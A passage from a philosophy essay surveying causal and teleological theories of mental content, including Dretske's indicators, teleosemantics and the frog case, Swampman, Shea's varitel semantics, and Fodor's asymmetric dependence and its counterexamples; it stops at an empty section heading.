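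A test that Dretske proposed for another purpose also counts against his theory. The test is that what a child has learned depends on which properties of the signal cause her response. He used it to explain why a child who learns about water has not also learned about the oxygen that water always contains. She does not respond to rust or air, which also contain oxygen. But the girl learning about dogs does respond to a fox at dusk. By the same test, she has learned something broader than dog, and the child who called the aeroplane a bird has learned something broader than bird.

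### Indicators that control behaviour

Correction does not always require a teacher. A bird that eats something foul learns to avoid it, although nobody intended it to. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske built a new theory on this kind of learning. Stich illustrates it in *Building Belief* (1990) with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage where pressing a bar delivers food, in this case only while a light is on.

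Let F be the condition that the light is on, C a state of the rat's brain that indicates F, and M the movement of pressing the bar. At first C has no effect on M. But when the rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, it gets food, and after some repetitions C comes to cause M. C gains this control *because* it indicates F, since pressing the bar in the dark would have brought no food. On Dretske's view, C thereby acquires the function of indicating F, and a state with that function represents F. If an electrode later produces C in the dark, the rat will press the bar. C does not then indicate that the light is on, but indicating this is still its function, so the rat misrepresents the light as on.

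The theory also gives content a part in explaining behaviour. C's electrical properties are enough to move the rat's muscles, which seems to leave nothing for its content to explain. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske responds by distinguishing *triggering causes* from *structuring causes*. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement triggers the cursor's motion. The hardware and the program are structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect rather than another. In the rat, C triggers the pressing, and the fact that C indicated the light is a structuring cause, because it explains why C came to be connected with pressing.

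One problem with this answer is that it makes content explain the rat's behaviour only through the rat's past. It's also unclear whether indication itself explains the behaviour. The rat's brain changed because C, the light and the food occurred together on a series of occasions. The same connection would have formed if they had occurred together by luck, with no law connecting them.

Stich doubts that the theory gives C a definite content, partly because it can be unclear what a state indicates. Monarch butterflies taste foul. Viceroys look like monarchs but, in Stich's example, taste fine. Suppose a species of bird lives throughout a region where monarchs are everywhere, but viceroys are common at one end and become gradually rarer until there are none at the other. The state that makes a bird avoid butterflies indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, and monarch-or-viceroy where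 viceroys are common. What it indicates changes somewhere in the middle, but no fact settles where. If a bird there avoids a rare viceroy, we cannot say whether it has made a mistake.

The theory works well when a symbol acquires its function in one place and occurs by mistake in another. Suppose a girl grows up where there are no foxes and learns to whistle when "X" occurs, because dogs then come to her. There "X" indicates dogs and acquires the function of indicating them. If she moves to fox country and whistles at a fox at dusk, her thought is false. But if she had lived among foxes from the start, and foxes in dim light had also caused "X", it would have indicated dog-or-dim-light-fox. Since it would never have indicated dogs, it could not have come to cause whistling because it indicated them. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990) similarly argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to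 establish the possibility of misrepresentation if what a state naturally means does not change over time.

Stich's other difficulty is that C indicates too many things. When the experimenter closes a switch, it turns on the light and closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food. So C indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, that the city's power grid is working, and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich is happy to exclude the power grid, but sees no way to choose among several of the rest. The choice matters because, if the experimenter secretly disconnected the food and left the light on, the rat would be right if C meant that the light was on and wrong if it meant that pressing would produce food. The fact that food made the rat learn is a reason to prefer the second content, but then we would have to say that the rat's visual response to a light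 represents a fact about the bar.

A less artificial case raises the same question. When Clyde is drunk, he fumbles with the lock and beats his dog, Fido, so Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. Fido's internal state indicates the sound, the fumbling, Clyde's drunkenness, Clyde's mood and the coming beating. Stich notes that Dretske offers no analysis of functions that would settle which of these the state is supposed to indicate.

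### Functions from natural selection

Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander are the best-known defenders of the view that functions come from natural selection. On this view, a heart has the function of pumping blood, and not of making a noise, because pumping helped ancestors with hearts survive and reproduce. For Millikan, an item's function depends on its history and not on its present properties or dispositions, so a heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping. Theories that explain content in this way are called *teleosemantic*. Their main idea, according to a discussion of Neander's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that a representation can be incorrect because a biological part can fail to do what it is for.

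The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this might happen with a symbol, "X". A mutation gives some rabbits neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs catch fewer of these rabbits, so the rabbits leave more offspring and the neurons spread. This requires no teacher, and the symbol can be innate. The neurons also need not be reliable. If freezing takes a few seconds and a dog would kill the rabbit, the neurons could spread even with nineteen out of twenty alarms false. Under Dretske's theory, such neurons could not represent dogs, because they never indicated dogs.

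Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, applies the idea to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Following Millikan, he distinguishes the *producer* of a call, the monkey that makes it, from its *consumer*, the monkey that responds. The consumer's response determines the content. A call that makes monkeys climb trees means that a leopard is near if climbing a tree is what a monkey should do to survive when a leopard is near.

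The standard test of these theories is the frog. A frog snaps its tongue at almost any small dark thing that moves past it, including a pellet that an experimenter flicks by. Cells in its visual system respond to such things and set off the snap. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were flies, and flies were food. The frog's ancestors would therefore have eaten equally well whether we describe the cells as detecting flies, food or small dark things. Fodor concluded that natural selection cannot settle which of these the cells represent. The three labels disagree about when the frog is mistaken:

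| Content of the frog's state | It snaps at a pellet | It snaps at an edible beetle | It snaps at a poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| fly | mistaken | mistaken | correct |
| frog food | mistaken | correct | mistaken |
| small dark moving thing | correct | correct | correct |

Millikan argues that the state that makes a frog snap at flies represents *frog food*. She considers the systems that use this state, which control the tongue and digest what it catches. In the past, these systems kept frogs alive only when the catch was nourishing. Whether it was small and dark, or a fly rather than a beetle, made no difference in itself. So a frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has made a mistake.

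Neander considers the system that produces the state, and concludes that the state represents *small dark moving thing*. The frog's visual system has the function of responding to certain features, and these must be features that can affect its eyes, which nourishment cannot. When a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system is doing what biologists say it does, so the frog is not mistaken, even though it gets no food. It would misrepresent something only if its visual system malfunctioned, for example if brain damage made the same cells respond to a large, pale thing.

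Each answer has a drawback. Millikan's gives the frog's cells a content that the frog cannot detect, while Neander's counts the clearest example of a mistake as a success. Applied to "X", Neander's reasoning would seem to favour a content such as *dog-shaped thing*, and then using "X" for a fox at dusk would not be a mistake. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls the claim that functions are indeterminate the main objection to the whole approach. Millikan herself grants, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, that what selection selected for is often indeterminate, but only locally. The frog's history may not determine which of two similar descriptions of its food is correct, but it does rule out most other contents.

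According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's objection suggests that the rabbits, too, might have survived by being sensitive to dog-look-alikes, since freezing at everything that looks like a dog includes freezing at dogs. Millikan and Neander replied that the explanation of the rabbits' survival must mention dogs, because dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes do not. But Nicholas Agar pointed out that this reasoning goes too far, because the rabbits' survival is explained by dogs being predators of a certain sort, not by their being dogs.

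Fodor also doubted that natural selection could produce a separate set of neurons for each thing people think about, though it could plausibly enlarge the brain or dedicate a region of it to faces. Nobody inherited a symbol for skyscrapers, for example. Millikan replies to such worries that natural selection produced the mechanisms of learning, and that what these mechanisms produce gets its functions from theirs. This seems right, but it makes the content of a learned symbol depend on the function of a general capacity for learning, which is harder to state than the function of a frog's tongue.

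### The creature without a history

If functions come from history, two creatures could have identical brains and only one have thoughts. In the standard case, which Dan Ryder recounts in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, lightning strikes the Florida Everglades and molecules happen to form an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. This *Swampman* would walk and talk like Davidson. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so teleosemantic theories imply that his brain states have no content. Ryder informally asked colleagues who wanted a naturalistic theory, and found that this implication was the main thing stopping them from accepting teleosemantics. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* adapts Shylock's speech to express their reaction, asking whether Swampman does not have senses and passions, and laugh when tickled.

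Millikan, Neander and Papineau have mostly accepted the result but denied that it matters. They see their theory as a discovery about what content is in the actual world, like the chemists' discovery that water is H₂O. An imaginary liquid that only looks like water does not refute that discovery. Neander added that biologists classify animals partly by descent, so if lightning assembled something that looked like a cow, it would not be a cow. I can't find a similarly obvious comparison for thought.

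But Swampman would answer questions, plan his route out of the swamp and avoid alligators, and we would naturally explain this behavior by his beliefs.

The same problem arises in ordinary evolution. The first rabbit born with the new neurons had no ancestors that had survived because of them, so its neurons had no function when they first made it freeze, although they worked just as its descendants' neurons would. Learning produces functions sooner than evolution does. On Dretske's 1988 theory, Swampman would begin to acquire contents as soon as the results of his behaviour changed what he did. On either view, a procedure for labelling brain states needs a history as well as a causal model, because scans of Davidson and a newly formed Swampman would be identical, but only Davidson's should receive labels.

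Jesse Prinz tried to combine causal regularities with a smaller amount of history. According to Artiga's *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* (2012), Prinz holds that "X" means dog if dogs cause "X" in all the nearby possible situations in which the person has that concept, and if a dog was its *incipient cause*, the thing that first gave rise to it. The first condition was meant to let Swampman have thoughts, since dogs would cause "X" in him too, and the second was meant to exclude look-alikes. But nothing caused Swampman's concepts in the relevant way, so, as Artiga points out, the second condition rules out the thoughts that the first was meant to allow.

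Artiga also questions why the first cause should matter so much. Suppose someone forms a concept on seeing a caiman and then applies it to crocodiles for the rest of his life. Prinz's conditions seem to imply that he is wrong every time. Prinz suggests that the person has acquired a new concept since seeing the caiman. If he acquired it with the first crocodile, then any misapplication would create a new concept, and error would again be impossible. If he acquired it later, there must have been one particular crocodile at which his use of the concept changed from incorrect to correct. Artiga finds it more plausible that the meaning changed gradually, which a theory based on the first cause cannot allow.

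### Shea's account

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, *varitel semantics*, uses both correlation and function but requires less of each. Salay (2021) describes the theory in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them* before criticising it. Shea wanted a theory less permissive than those that count any useful correlation as a representation. He also wanted to avoid Millikan's reliance on consumers, because it is hard to say which parts of a brain merely produce a representation and which use it.

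Shea starts from what an organism achieves. If a rat can reach a feeding place by a short route, a long one or a detour round an obstacle, reaching it is a *robust outcome*, one that the rat brings about in varied circumstances. It is also a *task function* if there is a suitable explanation of why the rat produces it, for instance that doing so helped its ancestors to reproduce, that it has helped this rat to survive, or that the rat learned to do it from the results. Shea looks for correlations between the rat's internal states and its surroundings that explain how it succeeds. In his words, "Correlations turn into content when they are exploited by a system". A correlation must explain the success directly, rather than by way of some further correlation.

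Shea's account improves on Dretske's treatment of the girl who whistles. Suppose she has always lived among foxes, and that when she whistles, dogs come and foxes run away. "X" is then correlated less closely with dogs than with dog-or-fox-in-dim-light. But she kept whistling only because dogs came. The correlation with dogs, though weaker, therefore explains her success better, and Shea's account can treat her whistling at a fox as a mistake. It is less clear that the account favours dog over *animal that comes when whistled for*, which explains her success at least as well. This is Agar's objection again, and any theory that ties content to the explanation of success will probably face some version of it.

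Salay objects that Shea has not shown that the contents are really there. Shea argues that representations explain what a chain of local causes, each neuron acting on the next, cannot, such as why the rat's different routes all lead to the same place. Salay replies that Shea is comparing representations with a weak alternative, because other explanations mention neither local chains nor representations. For example, dynamical systems theory describes how an animal and its surroundings change together over time, and researchers have used it to explain even mental imagery. Descriptions in terms of content can also be useful without being literally true, as argued by Daniel Dennett and others who call content an explanatory device.

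She also argues that Shea moves too quickly from neurons to thoughts. A thought has to be about something, but a group of neurons could lose its connection with dogs and go on doing something else in the brain. Salay suspects that "content" means different things in the two cases. A defender could reply that being a thought may be a role that neurons have for a time, as a person can be a referee for a time, though the role of referee depends on there being a game. Her objection about usefulness is harder to answer, but it concerns the status of the labels more than the choice among them. Someone who thinks that contents are only useful descriptions still needs a way to choose among them, and Salay grants that Shea has supplied a rigorous one.

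## Fodor's condition that the wrong causes depend on the right one

Stampe, Dretske and the defenders of natural functions all looked for a situation in which only the right thing causes a symbol, such as good light, a lesson, or the ponds where frogs evolved. According to *Covariance II*, Fodor briefly favoured ideal conditions himself, but he came to think this approach was wrong. People think of dogs when they see a lead hanging by the door, when somebody mentions cats, or for no reason they could name. They have made no mistake, and the thoughts are still about dogs. Fodor used the term *robustness* for the fact that a symbol keeps one meaning although many different things cause it.

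Robustness is a particular difficulty for theories that rely on functions, because no part of the brain has malfunctioned when one thought prompts another, as in Boghossian's case of the platypuses and the cows. Fodor concluded that a theory should allow all the causes and say what distinguishes the right one from the rest.

Fodor wanted to do this without mentioning functions, ideal circumstances or, at first, history. According to Mariano's *Double Disjunctivitis*, he required the result to be naturalistic and also *atomistic*, which means that it had to settle the content of each basic symbol without first settling the contents of others. He wanted only a sufficient condition. A state that meets it has a certain content, but a state that fails it might still have a content for some other reason. A labelling procedure based on the condition would therefore sometimes return no label.

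### The condition

Fodor published his proposal in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). Its central idea is *asymmetric dependence*. Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the idea with naming and paging. Nobody can page a person who has no name, but people can have names without ever being paged. Paging therefore depends on naming, but not the reverse.

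In the 1990 version, as Mariano sets it out, "X" means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s (the *law clause*);
2. Xs have actually caused some "X"s (the *history clause*);
3. whatever else actually causes "X"s does so only because Xs cause them, while Xs would cause "X"s without it, and this dependence holds at a single time (the *dependence clause*);
4. things other than Xs have actually caused some "X"s (the *robustness clause*).

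The 1987 version consisted essentially of the law clause and the dependence clause.

The laws in Fodor's theory are much weaker than laws of physics. Hilary Putnam explains in *A Theory of Reference* that Fodor has in mind the generalisations of sciences such as geology, for example that rocks of one stratum lie below those of another, other things being equal. Even a generalisation of this kind is too strong for cats and thoughts of cats, because many cats walk past without making anyone think of cats. Putnam takes the law to be only that cats often cause such thoughts, or cause them more often than any other single kind of thing does.

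This weakness matters because Fodor's starting point in 1987 was that a symbol expresses a property if *all and only* the things with that property cause it. The dependence clause deals with "only" by explaining why foxes do not count. "All" is a separate difficulty, because most of the world's dogs never cause "X" in any given person. But Cummins points out that if a theorist drops "all", the symbol might mean just the dogs that do cause it, or just the black-and-white ones. Fodor answered in 1987 that a reliable correlation is enough, provided it runs through a mechanism that responds to the traces the things leave. He meant this to cover even protons, which physicists detect only by their effects.

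The law clause must also describe a purely causal connection between Xs and the symbol. Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, writes that other things can cause the symbol only if an independent "semantic relation" holds between the symbol and Xs. If Fodor's condition relied on such a relation, it would presuppose the meaning it is supposed to explain.

### What it means to break a law

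Under the dependence clause, the fox link would fail if the dog link did. Philosophers describe the dog link's failure as *breaking* the law that dogs cause "X", which means changing things so that a dog, if one were there, could no longer cause "X". Getting rid of dogs need not break the law, because on Fodor's view a law can connect properties that nothing has. It could remain true that dogs cause "X" after the last dog had died. In a causal model, breaking the law amounts to deleting the arrow from dogs to "X" without removing the dogs.

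It is hard to say what else would be different if the arrow were gone. Putnam remarks that if someone asked him what would happen if cats didn't cause "cat", he would want to know what situation the person had in mind. Fodor preferred to treat dependence between laws as basic, and complained that attempts to analyse laws in other terms keep failing. Because he did not explain this dependence further, Boghossian uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things might have been. Worlds that differ less from the actual world count as nearer. Fodor often used possible worlds too.

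It is too strict to test whether "X" means dog by requiring that there be no possible world in which foxes cause "X" and dogs don't. Ned Block objected that a symbol, considered physically, is only a pattern, and any pattern could have meant something else. There is surely a world in which "cow" means tree, so that trees cause it and cows do not. Fodor replied, in a passage that Mariano quotes, that getting to Block's world takes two independent changes, breaking the link from cows and adding one from trees. A world with only the first change is nearer to ours than Block's is.

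Fodor's revised test therefore compares how near possible worlds are to ours. It requires that there be a world in which only dogs cause "X", and that this world be nearer to ours than any in which other things cause "X" and dogs don't.

### Removing the dog link and the fox link

Cummins divides the causal route into two steps, using mice and shrews. In the case of "X", a dog produces a doggy look, and the doggy look produces "X". A fox at dusk causes "X" because it produces the same look. (The look is itself a cause of "X", but Fodor has a separate argument for excluding sensory patterns.) There are three places to cut the route:

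| Cut | Can dogs still cause "X"? | Can foxes still cause "X"? |
|---|---|---|
| foxes no longer produce the doggy look | yes | no |
| the doggy look no longer produces "X" | no | no |
| dogs no longer produce the doggy look | no | yes |

Suppose we remove the dog link by cutting the connection between the doggy look and "X". This removes the fox link too, because foxes also caused "X" by looking doggy. Now suppose we restore that connection and remove only the fox link, by teaching the person how foxes differ from dogs. Foxes no longer look doggy to her, but dogs still cause "X". The fox link therefore depends on the dog link and not the reverse, so "X" means dog.

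But we could also have removed the dog link by changing the dogs. If a disease disfigured them all, they would no longer produce the doggy look, while foxes still would. The fox link would then remain without the dog link, so the test would give the wrong result. Cummins concludes that Fodor needs one rule for removing the dog link and another for removing the fox link. He admits that he has no decisive argument against using two rules, but he doubts that anything so contrived could explain why a symbol means what it does.

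Fodor's comparison of distances seems to supply a single rule, that the world in the first row of the table must be nearer than the world in the last. The first is nearer because one person's learning about foxes is a much smaller change than a transformation of every dog. But a closer rival is a world in which she learns to tell the two animals apart, keeps "X" for the foxes and starts using another symbol for dogs. That would take no more learning. It seems more remote because "X" is her symbol for dogs, but Fodor cannot give that reason. Several critics have argued that the dependence always rests on meaning in this way.

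If Fodor can find a permissible reason for the dependence, his condition excludes disjunctions such as dog-or-dim-light-fox, which the probabilistic theories failed to exclude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if dogs could not cause "X", then neither could dogs-or-foxes, since foxes cause it only because dogs do. But the law linking dogs-or-foxes to "X" could fail because foxes no longer caused "X", while dogs still did. How often each animal appears makes no difference. Cummins adds that when a symbol really does mean A-or-B, its link to A and its link to B are not supposed to depend on each other.

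The procedure also applies to the hearer who thinks of dogs when someone asks her about Fido. If she forgot that Fido is a dog's name, the question would no longer cause "X", but dogs still would. Breaking the link from dogs to "X" takes more than it did with the fox. We have to cut every route, including those that begin with a bark or a smell, because if we cut only the one that begins with the doggy look, as blindness might, she could still answer the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the intuition that the question would then lose its effect as well, since it causes "X" only because dogs do. That is plausible if the reason the words lead to this group of neurons, rather than a neighbouring one, is that dogs cause this group to fire.

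Boghossian argues that Fodor's condition, spelled out this way, closely resembles the theories it was meant to replace. Applying it amounts to finding the nearest world in which only one kind of thing can cause "X" and taking that kind of thing as the content. Stampe also looked for such a situation when he appealed to normal conditions. Fodor answered that the laws of nature allow Stampe's situations, whereas even the nearest of his own breaks an actual law. Boghossian says this answer confuses him, but he grants it for the sake of argument. The answer is strange because people do learn to tell foxes from dogs, and no law of nature prevents them.

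### Why the dependence must hold at a single time

A dog that has repeatedly heard a bell before being fed will salivate at the bell alone. The bell has this effect only because food does, and food would have it without any bell. If the dependence clause were about how the links arose, salivating would seem to mean food, and a dog that salivated at the bell when there was no food would be thinking something false. But salivation is not a thought, and at most it indicates that food is present.

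Fodor discussed this case in 1987, and it is the reason for the requirement that the dependence hold at a single time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation, breaking the basic law must break all the others at the same moment. A trained dog does not appear to meet this requirement. After training, the bell can cause salivation without food, so if food suddenly stopped causing salivation, the bell would presumably still cause it for a while.

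The requirement is also meant to help with unusual ways of learning. Someone might learn to apply "X" to dogs entirely by observing foxes. The link between "X" and dogs would then depend, in the order of learning, on the link between "X" and foxes, but we would not want to conclude that "X" means fox.

Cummins tests the requirement with a story about a tribe that needs mice for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise catching them on shrews. One child, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and would not recognise one, but she knows that shrews do not work in the potion. Cummins thinks that her symbol means mouse. Yet she would not have learned to use it for shrews if the tribe had not needed mice, and she would have no symbol for mice if she had not practised on shrews, so neither link is more basic. Fodor replies to such cases that only present dispositions matter, however they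 were acquired. Cummins calls this rather ad hoc. That seems a little unfair, since Fodor already had a reason for the requirement in the case of the salivating dog. But his reply does not obviously help with Broomhilda, because it is hard to see what in her present dispositions favours mice over shrews.

### What changed in 1990

In *"X" means X*, Adams and Aizawa (1992) trace Fodor's 1990 revisions to problems that other philosophers had raised, and argue that the new conditions are still both too strong and too weak.

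The history clause addresses a problem about things nobody can tell apart. A theory that relies only on laws can distinguish two contents only if, in some possible circumstance, one thing would cause the symbol and the other would not. Boghossian imagines a liquid, ABC, that exists on Pluto and behaves exactly like water except in gravity too strong for any human to survive. Anything that stopped ABC from causing a person's symbol for water would stop water too, so the symbol would mean water-or-ABC, even in someone who had never been near Pluto. The history clause excludes ABC because ABC has never actually caused the symbol, though Boghossian argues that the problem would return if our lakes and rivers contained traces of ABC.

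This clause makes content depend partly on history, which Fodor had hoped to avoid. Under the 1987 version, Swampman could have thoughts about dogs from his first moment, since his brain would already respond to dogs and foxes exactly as Davidson's did. The 1990 version assigns no content to his symbol until a dog has actually caused it. The theory therefore no longer shows that Swampman has thoughts before then, though he may still have them, because the condition is only sufficient.

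The robustness clause keeps the condition from applying too widely. Suppose that only measles ever causes a certain kind of spot. The spots then satisfy the dependence clause trivially, because there are no other causes whose links could fail to depend on measles. Without the robustness clause, the spots would mean measles in the way that a thought does. Fodor called the doctrine that everything means something *pansemanticism*, and he wanted to avoid it. Mariano quotes him as saying that "asymmetric dependence engenders content only if it produces robustness." Spots with a single kind of cause lack robustness, so they mean measles only in Grice's natural sense.

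### Fodor's reasons for preferring it

Fodor cared a great deal about atomism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, he had once accepted a version of *conceptual role semantics*, on which a symbol's content depends partly on its connections with other symbols, as "bachelor" is connected with "unmarried". He came to think that nobody could say which of these connections matter. If all of them do, two people who disagree about anything to do with dogs have different concepts of a dog, and since almost everyone has some odd beliefs, hardly anyone shares a concept with anyone else. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, for example, thought that chairs are mental. Fodor asked whether we should say that Berkeley lacked the concept of a chair or the concept of the mental. It is more natural to say that he had both and held a strange view about chairs.

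Beliefs play a smaller role in Fodor's theory. A person's symbol responds to dogs because she knows what they look like and that they bark, but this knowledge only maintains the link, and a blind person could have the same concept through quite different knowledge. In Fodor's view, what matters is that the symbol responds to dogs, and how it does so is an engineering question. A labelling procedure could therefore take one variable at a time. Putnam contrasts this with the view that an interpreter must assign meanings to all of a speaker's words together and keep adjusting them until the speaker makes as much sense as possible. Mariano, however, thinks this atomism led Fodor to overlook a problem in the other direction, which is that dogs cause many things in a brain besides "X", and something has to make "X" the one that stands for them.

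The condition also allows for mistakes in any circumstances, including those that Stampe and Dretske had to keep free of error. A healthy adult can be wrong in good light, and a child can be wrong on the first day of learning. An innate symbol can be misapplied too. Mistakes may even outnumber correct uses. A rabbit's alarm could be false nineteen times out of twenty and still mean dog, as long as the links that produce the false alarms depend on the link with dogs.

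Finally, the 1987 version could treat a symbol for unicorns in the same way as a symbol for horses, because laws can connect properties that nothing has. It required only a law that unicorns, if there were any, would cause the symbol. The theory loses this advantage when the history clause is added, since no unicorn has ever caused anything. A theorist who keeps the clause must say that every concept without instances is built up from simpler ones. Boghossian sees no good argument for that claim and calls the consequence of adding the clause terrible.

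## Counterexamples to asymmetric dependence

Fodor offered his condition as sufficient for content, not as necessary, so critics can attack it in two ways. They can look for a state that satisfies the condition but lacks the content it assigns, which would refute the theory. They can also look for thoughts that have content but fail the condition, which would leave the theory true but show that it applies to little.

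### Electrodes and drugs

Suppose "X" is a person's mental symbol for dogs, and the person loses all ability to recognise dogs or to think of them when someone mentions Fido. A well-placed electrode, or perhaps a hallucinogen, could still make the neurons for "X" fire. The electrode's ability to cause "X" therefore does not depend on dogs' ability to cause it, although the dependence clause requires such dependence for every cause other than dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits the objection to Adams and Aizawa, adds that essentially all brain events may be open to this kind of interference. If so, the condition would rarely or never apply and would have little relevance to cognitive science.

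Adams and Aizawa (1993), in *Fodorian semantics, pathologies, and "Block's problem"*, call this the *Pathologies Problem* and argue that, unlike Block's objection, it threatens Fodor's theory. Block imagined a world in which "cow" means tree, and Fodor could answer that this world is two changes away from ours. In the electrode case, a single change breaks the dog link and leaves the electrode link in place.

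Ted Warfield defended Fodor's theory by reinterpreting one of its conditions and adding another. Adams and Aizawa (1994), in *"X" means X: Fodor/Warfield Semantics*, replied that they had suggested both changes and that neither saves the theory.

The dependence clause seems to allow a narrower reading, because it mentions only what *actually* causes "X". If nobody has ever put an electrode into a person's brain, electrodes are not among the actual causes of that person's "X", and the clause does not apply to them. This reading avoids the electrode counterexample for most people, but it is less effective against those involving fevers, blows to the head and neurons that fire spontaneously. It also has the odd consequence that if a surgeon stimulated the right neurons once, "X" would no longer satisfy the condition, even if the patient went on recognising dogs exactly as before.

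An extra clause might instead count only causes that produce "X" through the sense organs. This would exclude electrodes and most drugs without mentioning meaning. But Fodor held that how dogs cause "X" makes no difference to its content, so it is hard to see why he should care whether a cause works through the eyes.

For a patient who really has had an electrode, the condition may assign the wrong content, which is worse than assigning none. She could lose the dog link and keep the electrode link just by forgetting about dogs. She could lose the electrode link and keep the dog link only if her neurons stopped responding to current from a wire but still responded to the currents that other neurons set up in them. The first change looks much smaller, so on Fodor's test the dog link depends on the electrode link and not the reverse, and "X" means stimulation by an electrode. A defender could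 say that insulating the wire is also a small change and would remove the electrode link. But that changes the cause and leaves the person alone, and Fodor could not allow the same thing for dogs, since disfiguring all the dogs would leave foxes as the basic cause.

One response is to drop the requirement that a single condition handle foxes, questions and electrodes. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992) argue in *Robustness without asymmetry* that "the disjunction problem" covers several related problems, and that nobody has shown that they need the same solution. A philosopher who assumes that they do may reject a good solution to one because it doesn't solve the others. This seems right, and it makes the electrode case less damaging to causal theories in general, but it doesn't help Fodor, because his clause covers every cause of "X" other than Xs. Manfredi and Summerfield also conclude that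 Fodor fails to give conditions that are both sufficient and naturalistic.

### Kinds that nobody can tell apart

Two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, are both called jade. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers the period when nobody could distinguish them, even by chemical tests. Let "J" be the mental symbol that both minerals caused in a carver of that time. If jadeite had been unable to cause "J", nephrite would have been unable to cause it too, and vice versa. Each link depends on the other, so "J" means neither jadeite nor nephrite.

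According to the encyclopedia, the condition also rules out the natural answer that "J" means jade, because the jade link and each of the other two links depend on each other.

The disjunction problem would return if a defender replied that jadeite *is* jade and so is not one of the other causes that have to depend on jade. Dogs and foxes are both dogs-or-foxes, so by the same reasoning neither would count as another cause if "X" meant dog-or-fox. The remaining causes, such as a lead hanging by the door, depend on dogs and so presumably on dogs-or-foxes too. "X" would then satisfy the condition for dog-or-fox as well as for dog. To prevent this, Fodor has to treat being a dog and being a dog-or-fox as two properties with separate laws. But then being jadeite and being jade are also two properties, and the encyclopedia's argument succeeds.

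The asymmetric-dependence condition should have assigned a content in this case. Boghossian follows Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a term for a natural kind applies to whatever kind makes up most of the local samples. "Gold" therefore does not apply to iron pyrites, even if a few of the first samples were pyrites. When two kinds make up the samples, as with jade, people are inclined to say the term applies to both.

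Water is a harder test because one of the two candidates is clearly right. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a liquid called XYZ looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. People on Earth would call it water if they met it. Fodor's history clause excludes XYZ for anyone who has never encountered it. Fodor also argued, in a passage that Boghossian quotes, that the dependence is asymmetric even without that clause. In a world where a person's symbol responded only to H₂O, she would need some way to tell the liquids apart, such as a better instrument. In a world where it responded only to XYZ, she would also need to lose her current disposition to use the symbol only for liquid of the same kind as her local samples. The second world is therefore further from the actual world.

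This argument doesn't help with jade, because the carver's local samples include both minerals. It also doesn't help if our own lakes contain traces of ABC, Boghossian's undetectable double of water. Boghossian takes the theory to imply that the symbol would then mean water-or-ABC, which would be the wrong meaning. If the condition is applied as the encyclopedia applies it, the theory would assign the symbol no meaning at all. Fodor admitted that his theory was "just a soupçon verificationist", meaning that it makes what people can think about depend a little on what they could tell apart. He thought this was harmless because only things that have actually caused the symbol matter. Boghossian replies that people can mean one thing and not another without being able to distinguish them, whether the other is on Pluto or in the nearest river. This reply is convincing for water and traces of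 ABC, but less so for a symbol that the two liquids cause equally often, because it is unclear what would make one of them the symbol's meaning.

### Why foxes should depend on dogs

Another objection is that even if the dependences exist, they need an explanation. "X" is a neurochemical event, and many things could presumably cause such an event independently of one another. So there must be some reason why foxes can cause it only because dogs can. The obvious reason is that "X" means dog and people sometimes mistake foxes for dogs. But then the meaning of "X" explains the dependence, whereas Fodor wanted the dependence to explain the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites versions of this objection by Seager, Wallis, Gibson, and Adams and Aizawa.

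In reply to Boghossian's version of this worry, which concerns water, Fodor conceded that the additional change needed to reach the XYZ world is a change in someone's intention to use a symbol for a kind of stuff. But he denied that the theory has to specify that the change is in an intention. The theory only requires that one world differ from ours in more ways than another. More generally, the condition specifies a pattern of dependence but not what sustains it.

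This reply shows that the wording of the condition satisfies the naturalistic ban, but not that the pattern could exist before there was any meaning. We might define a stop sign as a sign that makes drivers stop, without using the word "meaning". But drivers stop because they know what the sign means, so the definition would not explain how the sign came to mean anything.

For Fodor's theory to explain content, something other than meaning has to produce the dependence. With look-alikes, a good candidate is the ordinary causal fact that a fox at dusk causes "X" by looking like a dog. But this fact alone shows only that foxes and dogs both cause "X" through the doggy look, not that the link from foxes to "X" depends on the link from dogs to "X". A natural explanation of why dogs are basic is that the look came to cause "X" because dogs had it. Fodor cannot rely on this history, because he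 required the dependence to hold at a single time, however it arose. The question about Fido is a harder case, because its words lead to thoughts of dogs only in someone who understands them.

If only the pattern of dependence matters, it should produce content wherever it occurs. *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* (1998) argues that some asymmetric dependences have nothing to do with meaning. Allergies seem to provide an example. People who are allergic to birch pollen often react to raw apples, because their antibodies against a protein in the pollen also bind to a similar protein in the fruit. The antibodies usually bind the pollen protein more tightly, so if they bound both proteins slightly less well, the reaction to apples would stop first. Birch pollen causes the reaction and has done so in the past, and apples cause it too, but only because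 the antibodies fit pollen. If we set aside drugs that trigger the same cells, as we had to do for "X", the reaction satisfies Fodor's clauses. Yet a person whose mouth itches after eating an apple has not misrepresented the apple as birch pollen. Fodor could confine his condition to symbols used in thinking, but he would then need a naturalistic account of what makes something a symbol.

### Measuring the distance between worlds

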